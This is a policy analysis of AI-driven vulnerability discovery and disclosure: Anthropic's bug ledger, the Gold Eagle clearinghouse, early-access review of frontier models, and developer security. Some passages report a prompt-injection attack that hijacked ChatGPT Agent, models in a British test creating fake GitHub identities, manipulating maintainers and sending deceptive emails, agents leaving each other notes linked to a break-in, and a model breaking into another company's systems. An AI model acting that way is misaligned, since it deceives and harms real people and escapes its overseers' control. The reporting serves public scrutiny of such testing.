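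Anthropic also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It later announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Maintainers can use credits to have a model draft and test patches. But many of them lack time, and of these sums, only the $4 million in donations could pay directly for someone's working hours.

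### What the public ledger shows

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals for the open-source work and a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match it. The ledger shows the affected project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

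Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has counted the ledger's entries several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger in early September with its 2 November update. Over those eight weeks, Anthropic added about 1,500 findings a week, while recorded fixes grew by about two a week. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure".

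*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, when the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By 2 November, the dashboard total had reached 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Findings with an entry in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
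| Fixes marked in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched flaws on the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

The dashboard showed maintainers patching about 26 flaws a week, while the ledger showed two. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully enough. The gap may also arise because a patched flaw may not appear as fixed until its disclosure period ends. Either way, anyone citing "two fixes a week" should say that the figure comes from the ledger.

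The figure of 1,500 findings a week is also easy to misread, because it includes false alarms and repeats. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the findings, which it calls candidates, as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced before anyone checked it. A fairer comparison is between fixes and the reports maintainers received. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. In May the share was about 6%, going by Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, which counted 97 patches among nearly 1,600 reports.

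That is an improvement, but at 26 patches a week, maintainers would still need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent them no new ones.

The dashboard also shows where the work piles up. About 28,000 candidates were waiting for a review or a report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the flaws they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched only 629 flaws. Anthropic could shorten the review queue by paying more reviewers, but this would lengthen the maintainers' queue unless somebody also paid for fixes.

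### What the counts miss

Outsiders cannot yet check most of the findings. Only 19% had an entry in the ledger by November, and many of those entries did not yet show the project's name. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing the fix, so Anthropic has to search for such patches itself and probably misses some.

The dashboard covers only the open-source work, so it may leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual. It also said that businesses using Claude Security, a separate product with a publicly available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, compared with 26 for the open-source work. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, without waiting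 for a volunteer. Many of those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that having staff and authority to fix the code matters more than having a better scanner.

VulnCheck's Garrity searched CVE records, security advisories and changes to the Linux kernel as well as the ledger, and traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. These made up only about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to that point. None of these counts measures how many users have installed the fixes.

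Garrity knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws, and took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because the number should also be low if the project worked and maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

Garrity also saw the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But Anthropic labels a finding "duplicate" in the ledger only when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings. It puts findings that repeat an already known issue under "withdrawn", along with some other cases, and that category grew by only 174. Other researchers do sometimes find a flaw first. The ledger included 18 published flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in one case described by VulnCheck, a company called AISLE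 found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report.

Anthropic admitted that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of each other, so it had told some maintainers about the same flaw more than once. It could have prevented this without a coalition.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability intelligence, which tells customers which flaws attackers are likely to use. It therefore has a commercial reason to argue that large numbers of discoveries mean little without such information. Garrity's counts deserve more trust than the conclusions because outsiders can check the counts against the ledger. One of the most useful counts compares severity ratings. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

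When Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's figures on 11 November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had not answered a request for comment. In its May update, Anthropic had given a general explanation for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day period remained, some patches went uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded.

The first reason is now much weaker, because the 90 days had passed by late August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, almost 1,000 of its reports would still have had no patch in November, although some of those were probably false alarms or duplicates. The other two reasons remain plausible, and of these a coalition can address only overload.

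### Reports that no human has reviewed

On 8 October Anthropic said that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with OSS Scanner, a service modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers who opt in can request a scan and sort the results themselves. No human reviews the model's reports before maintainers receive them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk.

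There is a reasonable case for this, since maintainers know their code better than an outside firm does, can choose when to run a scan, and don't have to take part. A well-staffed project might prefer getting twenty false alarms today to learning of one confirmed flaw after the report has sat in someone else's queue for four months.

But the opt-in service also moves the work of checking reports to people who already have too much of it. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that a very large number of devices use to transfer data. On 6 November he said that Anthropic had sent 45 reports. Of the 34 he had looked into, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided, by VulnCheck's account. So only about a quarter of the reports with a verdict described a real vulnerability. Other projects may get better results, because this is only one project and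 careful researchers had already searched curl's code many times.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, but the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts a bug as valid if it later proves to be a duplicate or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The rate therefore does not necessarily contradict Stenberg's experience, and for a maintainer deciding whether to opt in, it does not mean a 94% chance that a report will be worth the time.

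The November dashboard lists 3,225 reports sent to maintainers without review by an outside firm, down from the nearly 5,000 unverified reports Anthropic mentioned in October. Anthropic says the total fell because it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If the two figures describe the same reports, roughly a third of the unreviewed reports were repeats or mistakes. Even after this correction, unreviewed reports make up 63% of everything Anthropic has reported. Yet *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still says that every report "generally reflects" a finding that a human researcher has confirmed.

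Unreviewed reports better suit projects with paid security staff. For a project run by two volunteers, a coalition should keep human review and send a tested patch with each report. Every project that opts in should be able to set a weekly limit on reports, and the sender should remove duplicates among its own reports before submitting them.

### How Gold Eagle works

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has a wider task than any one developer's project. Besides sorting reports, it is supposed to confirm that flaws are real and stop participants from scanning the same software twice, under Executive Order 14409. The law firm Steptoe lists the six officials responsible: the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the defence secretary, the homeland security secretary, and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency. The White House announced Gold Eagle's launch on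 14 July 2026.

The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Department of War, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government were working together to decide which flaws to fix first and to fix them. CISA's role is the clearest because it already runs the national programme for coordinated disclosure. Officials have said much less publicly about the Department of War's role, apart from Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise of a "wartime footing".

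Reports go through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA sponsors it, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that people can use it without giving their names. The institute also runs the CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts have long helped vendors and the people who find flaws deal with each other.

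Accounts differ on whether reports go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. Steptoe wrote that people report flaws to VINCE, which refers them to Gold Eagle. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, drew on an August CISA fact sheet that describes the reverse order. Gold Eagle screens AI-generated reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that qualify then become cases in VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that CISA also told people to keep using VINCE for ordinary reports and to report an attack under way through the existing incident channels. A company that has only an unpatched flaw and no contact at the agencies should probably start with VINCE.

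The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and ranking flaws. By early December, the government had apparently published no count of reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed. Without those figures, nobody outside Gold Eagle can tell whether it is doing better or worse than Anthropic, whose ledger has errors and gaps but at least gives critics figures to examine.

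### The objections to Gold Eagle

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, doubts that Gold Eagle can do much to reduce duplicated scanning. She told Cybersecurity Dive that it "only works on the people inside the tent", since researchers elsewhere will scan what they like and report directly to maintainers. The government could more realistically stop its own agencies from scanning the same code. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, also expected few people to report flaws to Gold Eagle first.

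Another worry is staffing. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The institute plans to use automation and AI to sort incoming reports, which should help with obvious duplicates. But Anthropic has capable models, and the six security firms it has under contract had still reviewed only 6,376 findings in total by November. A clearinghouse that accepts reports from everyone will need far more reviewers or a strict rule about which reports it takes.

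A single store of unpatched flaws would also attract criminals and foreign governments. Moussouris asked why they would attack more than a thousand projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". CISA's own record adds to the concern, since Luta Security says the agency left access keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Officials said at the launch that they were building a way to share details of flaws without leaking them. They could also reduce the risk by storing less. To spot most duplicates, the clearinghouse needs only the program's name, its version and the flaw's location in the code, so the working exploit can stay with whoever found the flaw.

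Other critics see little need for the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already "doing a great job". Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, would have preferred more resources for existing bodies. Companies may hesitate to hand over a flaw that has no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government had given few details about how it would protect those who report flaws. A senior official called the effort "fundamentally challenged" without the expiring 2015 information-sharing law.

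### What Gold Eagle could add

Moussouris also made a good case for a clearinghouse that would confirm flaws and remove duplicates before reports reached maintainers, then send the fixes to everyone affected. She argued that this would "convert AI noise into defensive signal". Lorenc thought the worry about confirming flaws was a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at separating real ones from AI-generated nonsense. That may be true of large companies with experienced teams, but Stenberg's results three months later suggest that it is not yet true of unreviewed reports to open-source projects. And if one developer sent maintainers so many duplicates of its own findings, several developers scanning the same code will probably produce many more.

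The government can also contribute intelligence that private projects mostly lack. Its agencies know which systems foreign hackers want to enter and which industries criminal gangs are attacking. A maintainer with 40 open reports could use that knowledge to choose which to fix first. An operator who cannot update an old industrial controller could learn another way to block the attack. Lorenc said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, argued that local governments and other small operators would gain most because they cannot do this research themselves.

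Luta Security points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency cannot all follow one central ranking of patches, because each depends on different systems. Gold Eagle would do better to share facts such as whether attackers are using a flaw, which products contain it and whether a temporary defence exists, and let each operator decide what to patch first.

### Who should lead it

The Treasury has reason to be involved because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, and a failure of the payment system could stop much of the economy. Fedwire, which banks use to send each other money instantly, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

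But this shows only that the Treasury has a lot to lose. Coordinating work on flaws depends on trust, and Moussouris argued that researchers, maintainers and vendors have built that trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA over decades, while the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Stamos pointed out that Congress had given the job to CISA, and he wanted the government to restaff the agency and rebuild its partnerships.

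The critics are probably right about the daily work. A volunteer who maintains an image library has no reason to know anyone at the Treasury, and may ignore an email from it. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff, so giving it the lead without more money would fix little. A sensible division would let CISA and the CERT Coordination Center handle reports, while the Treasury brings in the banks and argues for a budget. The Treasury has not argued for a budget so far, since it made no specific funding request for 2027.

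### The industry-led projects

Several private projects for handling flaws began at around the same time as Gold Eagle, and each concentrates on different steps.

| Project | Who started it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinates disclosure and runs a shared response team for critical open-source software |
| Athena | Chainguard | Organises the findings that come in |
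| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia | Shares open tools for finding flaws, judging whether attackers could exploit them, and managing patches |

Luta Security argues that Gold Eagle overlaps with Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, and that another organisation may add to the confusion it was meant to reduce. Overlap is harmless when two projects both build scanning tools, because users will pick the better one. It is more harmful in reporting, because a maintainer who hears about one flaw from Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle has to work out that all three reports describe the same flaw.

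Lightwell and Akrites are the most interesting efforts for a coalition that wants to relieve maintainers. Lightwell's customers pay for fixes, so it can pay engineers to write them without depending on volunteers or grants. Prospective customers should ask whether the fixes also go back to the public project, because otherwise everyone else who uses the software stays exposed. Akrites can send a team to help a struggling project, which is closer to what overloaded maintainers need than another list of flaws. Anthropic says it supports both Akrites and Gold Eagle, so its findings could become a first test of whether the two can avoid duplicating work.

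The projects' leaders know about the problem. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that they hoped the projects would work smoothly with the clearinghouse and each other, and predicted there would be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". No such flowchart has become standard, so a coalition should write its own.

### Who should hear of a flaw first

The maintainer or vendor should come first, because nobody else can normally publish an official fix and every extra person who knows raises the chance of a leak. A simple order for the rest would be:

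1. Tell a coordinator, such as Akrites or the CERT Coordination Center, if the maintainer does not answer or if the flaw affects many products. Anthropic's policy sets the limit for an answer at 15 days.
2. Tell the companies that build the code into their own products, in confidence, once a fix exists, so that they can prepare their updates.
3. Tell operators and the public together when the fix is ready. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims for the agency, the vendor and the finder to publish at the same time, so that users get one clear account.

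If attackers are already using the flaw, operators should hear about a temporary defence immediately, even before a patch exists. The finder can usually describe how to block the attack without explaining how to carry it out.

Governments should not normally learn of a flaw before the maintainer does. An agency cannot fix somebody else's software library, and finders may fear that the National Security Agency, which has a seat at Gold Eagle and also breaks into foreign systems, would rather use a flaw than see it fixed. If a flaw threatens several essential services at once, there is good reason to tell CISA on the same day as the maintainer, but not earlier.

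For flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. The old limit was 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic aims to share details then. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

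There is a good argument for shorter deadlines. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, and another model may find the same flaw at any time, so 90 days of secrecy protects users less than it once did. A shorter deadline also pressures companies that can afford to fix their products but have been slow to do so.

For an overloaded volunteer, though, the pressure may only lead to a flaw being published before it is fixed. In November, maintainers still hadn't patched thousands of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and publishing after 30 days could give attackers the details of many flaws that nobody has had time to fix. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, and that promise matters more than the deadline. A coalition could strengthen the promise by starting the 30 days only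 when the maintainer has room for the report under the agreed weekly limit, and by offering an engineer to any project about to miss its deadline.

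## Giving early access to new models and protecting the companies that build them

Maintainers and operators have more time to fix flaws if they can use a new model before attackers can. With early access, a developer lets government testers and a few chosen defenders use a model before everyone else. In return, the testers bring knowledge of real attackers that the developer lacks, and their agencies can help it guard the model against theft. The defenders repair their own systems and tell the developer how the model behaves in ordinary work.

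Exchanging early access for protection has drawbacks for both companies and governments. A developer that gives more people access to an unreleased model also gives thieves more ways to steal it, and may have to postpone a launch while competitors catch up. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it.

### The framework in Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary version of this trade. The order's text, in the Federal Register, describes it in five steps:

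1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified test, and may share the results with the developer.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer can let the government use a model that passes for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
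5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early.

The case for keeping the test secret is reasonable. Attackers could learn from a public test which abilities worry officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But developers cannot easily plan a launch around a test they have not seen. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold.

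The 30 days cover only the period before a model is released to partners, and the public usually gets it later still, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick. For example, if a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the government uses the full 30 days, partners get it on 31 March. If the public release follows three weeks later, it falls on 21 April, 51 days after the government got the model.

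Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Officials probably shortened this period before 22 May, because the draft leaked that day was nearly identical to the final text, as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

Government access must come with "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure, but the order leaves the details to the framework. The most important detail for a developer is where the model runs. If officials test it through a connection to the developer's servers, nobody has to copy the weights, but the developer may be able to see what the testers ask. Classified questions would need a separate, secure copy of the model.

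The framework ends with a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, so nothing in that section of the order authorises the government to require a permit before a company develops or releases a model. The clause protects companies less than it seems to, because it leaves the government's other legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them to apply export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred Anthropic from giving the models to any foreign national, even inside the United States, so the company disabled them for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to "volunteer" would have to sue under some other law.

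The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge whether it has been met, which leaves no outside expert to catch errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking while agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on fees from AI companies. But they rely on the Defense Department, so they would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

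### An unpublished rulebook

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 4 August officials took a group of companies through the document at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing at the meeting did not itself give the government access to any models. Meta's agreement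 was still progress for the government, which had been pressing the company to join voluntary reviews in late June, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

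Reviewers can best judge what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, since safeguards often change late. But some dangers arise earlier. Nolan reported that OpenAI researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents in tests involving an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. A review that starts 30 days before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident. The limits on employees might help a little if, as Nolan suspects, they apply to the developer's own staff, but they would cover only the last month of what may be many months of internal use.

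There are practical reasons to exclude open-weight models. The government cannot expect Chinese developers to submit models to the NSA, and anyone can test an open model after its release. Excluding American open-weight models is harder to justify. Early testing matters more for them because an open-weight release is permanent, whereas a company can add safeguards to a closed model after launch. Some open-weight developers also complained to Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

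Secrecy also makes it harder to join. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not at the briefing could face a complicated choice about opting in to rules they had not read. A better arrangement would keep the test questions classified and publish everything else, none of which would help an attacker: the kinds of model covered, the time limits, the confidentiality terms and how to challenge a decision.

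### What "voluntary" meant for GPT-5.6

Semafor expected the framework to mirror reviews already under way. The best-documented is the review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government about their participation. It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", partly because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders.

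Other accounts describe more pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Sources told Tom's Hardware that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without agencies' approval. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

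The official was probably right about the law, but OpenAI knew that the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before the preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The think tank often criticises Trump, but people on the right made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, in effect called it the same thing.

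However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). So fear of export controls cannot explain why OpenAI began cooperating, though it may explain why the company accepted a limited launch it disliked.

The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The framework may make later reviews more predictable for the companies that have read it, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know which releases since August have gone through it. On 30 September, the news service of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a separate White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach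 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), not the NSA, tested GPT-5.6. CAISI works through agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the CHRO Association reported that CAISI had updated older deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, so developers could end up dealing with two groups of testers. An agreement should specify whether one group can reuse the other's results.

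CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards, and neither seems to work to a fixed timetable. They differed most clearly in 2026 in how much they told the public. The British institute published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, described the simulated network the model had attacked and explained the limits of the test. Public accounts of CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 mention that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, but they don't include the testers' findings. A hospital deciding how urgently to patch its systems could have used the British results but would have learned almost nothing from the accounts of the American tests.

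The clearest case of testing that led to a fix came in 2025, when CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining the flaws with hidden instructions to the model, they could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said the attack worked about half the time and that it fixed both flaws within one business day. This is good evidence for testing by people with different skills, since the attack needed both ordinary hacking and prompt injection.

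The June case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to learn from because neither the government nor Anthropic gave much technical detail. Forlini reported that the two worked together to strengthen the models' security before the government lifted the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said only that the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a serious flaw or whether the company and the officials simply reached an agreement.

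Government testing can cause harm. In July the British institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards, which is a normal way to measure the worst a model can do. Nolan reported that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers and sent deceptive emails. The institute said a few connected behaviours accounted for all 19 actions, and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

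The institute deserves credit for publicly reporting this incident, but its agreements with developers should have prevented it. Any testing agreement needs a containment clause specifying which systems the model may reach, who monitors it, who can stop it, and who contacts the victims if it gets out.

### Choosing who gets the head start

Testers need early access to a model to judge it, and defenders need it to prepare before attackers get a similar one. The method of choosing the defenders changed several times in 2026. Anthropic picked the partners in Project Glasswing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). For Mythos 5, the government allowed Anthropic to serve roughly 100 companies and federal agencies while everyone else waited.

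None of these methods came with public rules. A&O Shearman's lawyers noted that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI limited its first release to around 20 organisations and did not disclose even what kinds they were. Outsiders therefore could not check whether any of them ran a power grid or a water supply.

The choice of which firms get early access matters because those firms gain a great deal. Suppose two payment companies each have 40 serious flaws that a new model can find, and each can fix ten a week. The company that gets the model four weeks early has fixed all its flaws by the public release. Its competitor still has all 40 on that day and needs four weeks to fix them, during which attackers can use the same model. The first company can also tell customers that it is safer, and its engineers have had a month's practice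 with a tool that may be useful for much more than security.

A&O Shearman advised infrastructure companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. This is sensible advice for a client, and it shows that firms with good lawyers in Washington do well when there are no selection criteria. The Center for American Progress worries about deliberate favouritism. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested. The think tank does not allege that either has happened, but people outside the process would probably not notice if it had.

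The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A coalition that hands out early access could do this without waiting for the government. Useful rules would include:

- Favour organisations that can fix software many others use, including the suppliers of hospitals too small to run a frontier model themselves.
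- Require proof that a partner can fix what it finds and keep the model secure.
- Limit partners to defensive work until the general release, so that they cannot use the head start to build competing products.
- Give rejected applicants a reason and one chance to appeal to somebody who did not make the decision.
- Publish the number of partners in each sector, even if their names have to stay secret.

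The size of the group is a harder problem, since every extra partner adds risk as well as protection. Founders could admit partners in stages, starting with those who write widely used software and adding operators once the first fixes are ready to install.

### Protecting the developers from state attackers

Choosing partners carefully achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can steal the model from its developer. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. They interviewed senior specialists, had 14 people score the options at a workshop, and asked seven more how difficult each would be. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents.

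Gekker and colleagues use a scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation. They estimate how long developers would need to reach the top three levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| SL-3 | Moderately sophisticated | About one year, with private investment |
| SL-4 | Highly sophisticated | Two to three years, with private investment |
| SL-5 | States with billion-dollar budgets | At least five years, with government support |

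A private company can hire guards and investigators, but it cannot reach SL-5, the top security level, on its own, partly because it lacks the legal powers of a state. SL-5 requires isolated computing sites with classified protection, and counterintelligence officers who can detect a foreign intelligence service recruiting an employee.

Cost is the other reason. Suppose protection against states would cost a developer an extra $3 billion, save it $1 billion in expected losses, and save everyone else $5 billion. A company that paid for it alone would be $2 billion worse off, even though the total benefit is twice the cost. A government contribution of more than $2 billion would make the protection worthwhile for the company, and anything below $5 billion would still leave the public better off. The real figures are unknown, but companies face the same problem whenever most of the harm from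 theft would fall on others.

Gekker and colleagues suggest several ways to share the cost. Developers could use secure computing sites run by the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear secrets. Government hackers could test a developer's defences with methods private testers lack. Agencies could also promise to buy from companies that reach a certain level of security, or set a minimum for all developers so that careful ones do not fall behind. The contracts would have to be long, since five years is more than a presidential term.

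Older public-private partnerships may be a poor guide to working with AI companies. In the past, government was usually the main developer of the technology, so it could build in security requirements from the start. AI companies develop frontier models mostly for other customers and decide the design themselves. By the time officials see a model, its developer may have copied it to many data centres and given hundreds of employees access. Government has to offer companies something valuable enough to change those choices, or make security a legal duty.

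### Vetting the staff

An intruder can bypass a developer's defences if an employee will copy the model's weights. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get American technology jobs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Ordinary background checks mainly cover criminal records and past jobs, so they would not reveal that a foreign intelligence service was pressing someone to cooperate.

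Government clearance checks go much further and can cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They sometimes include a polygraph test. Gekker and colleagues would adapt these checks to AI companies, with stricter ones for people who can access model weights. They would also repeat the checks, since an employee's debts or contacts can change after hiring.

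Full clearances would not suit many researchers. They are usually open only to US citizens, while Anthropic had so many foreign users and employees that the June controls affected its own staff. Intrusive questions about health could also drive away people every laboratory wants to hire. Gekker and colleagues accept that excessive restrictions can slow research. They propose a tailored check instead, which looks for signs of foreign intelligence contact without granting a formal clearance. This is the better starting point, provided that employees can see and challenge investigators' conclusions about them.

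The cheapest measure is to reduce the number of people who can copy a model's weights. A developer can do this now, without waiting for a new law or for the five years that SL-5 would take.

The experts ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. They ranked public-private partnerships sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are the judgements of a small group. Three of the paper's authors also have a disclosed commercial interest, since they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Outside testing is needed, but outside testers can also be a weak point. Nolan reported that Irregular had misconfigured a test in which a Meta model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems.

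### When a developer refuses

Voluntary access may fail when it matters most, because a developer that suspects its model is dangerous, or urgently needs revenue, has the strongest reason to avoid a test. A developer with a safe model loses little by submitting it. Under the framework, the government seems able only to persuade a reluctant developer or threaten to use other legal powers. The reported terms also let a company avoid the review entirely by releasing the model's weights.

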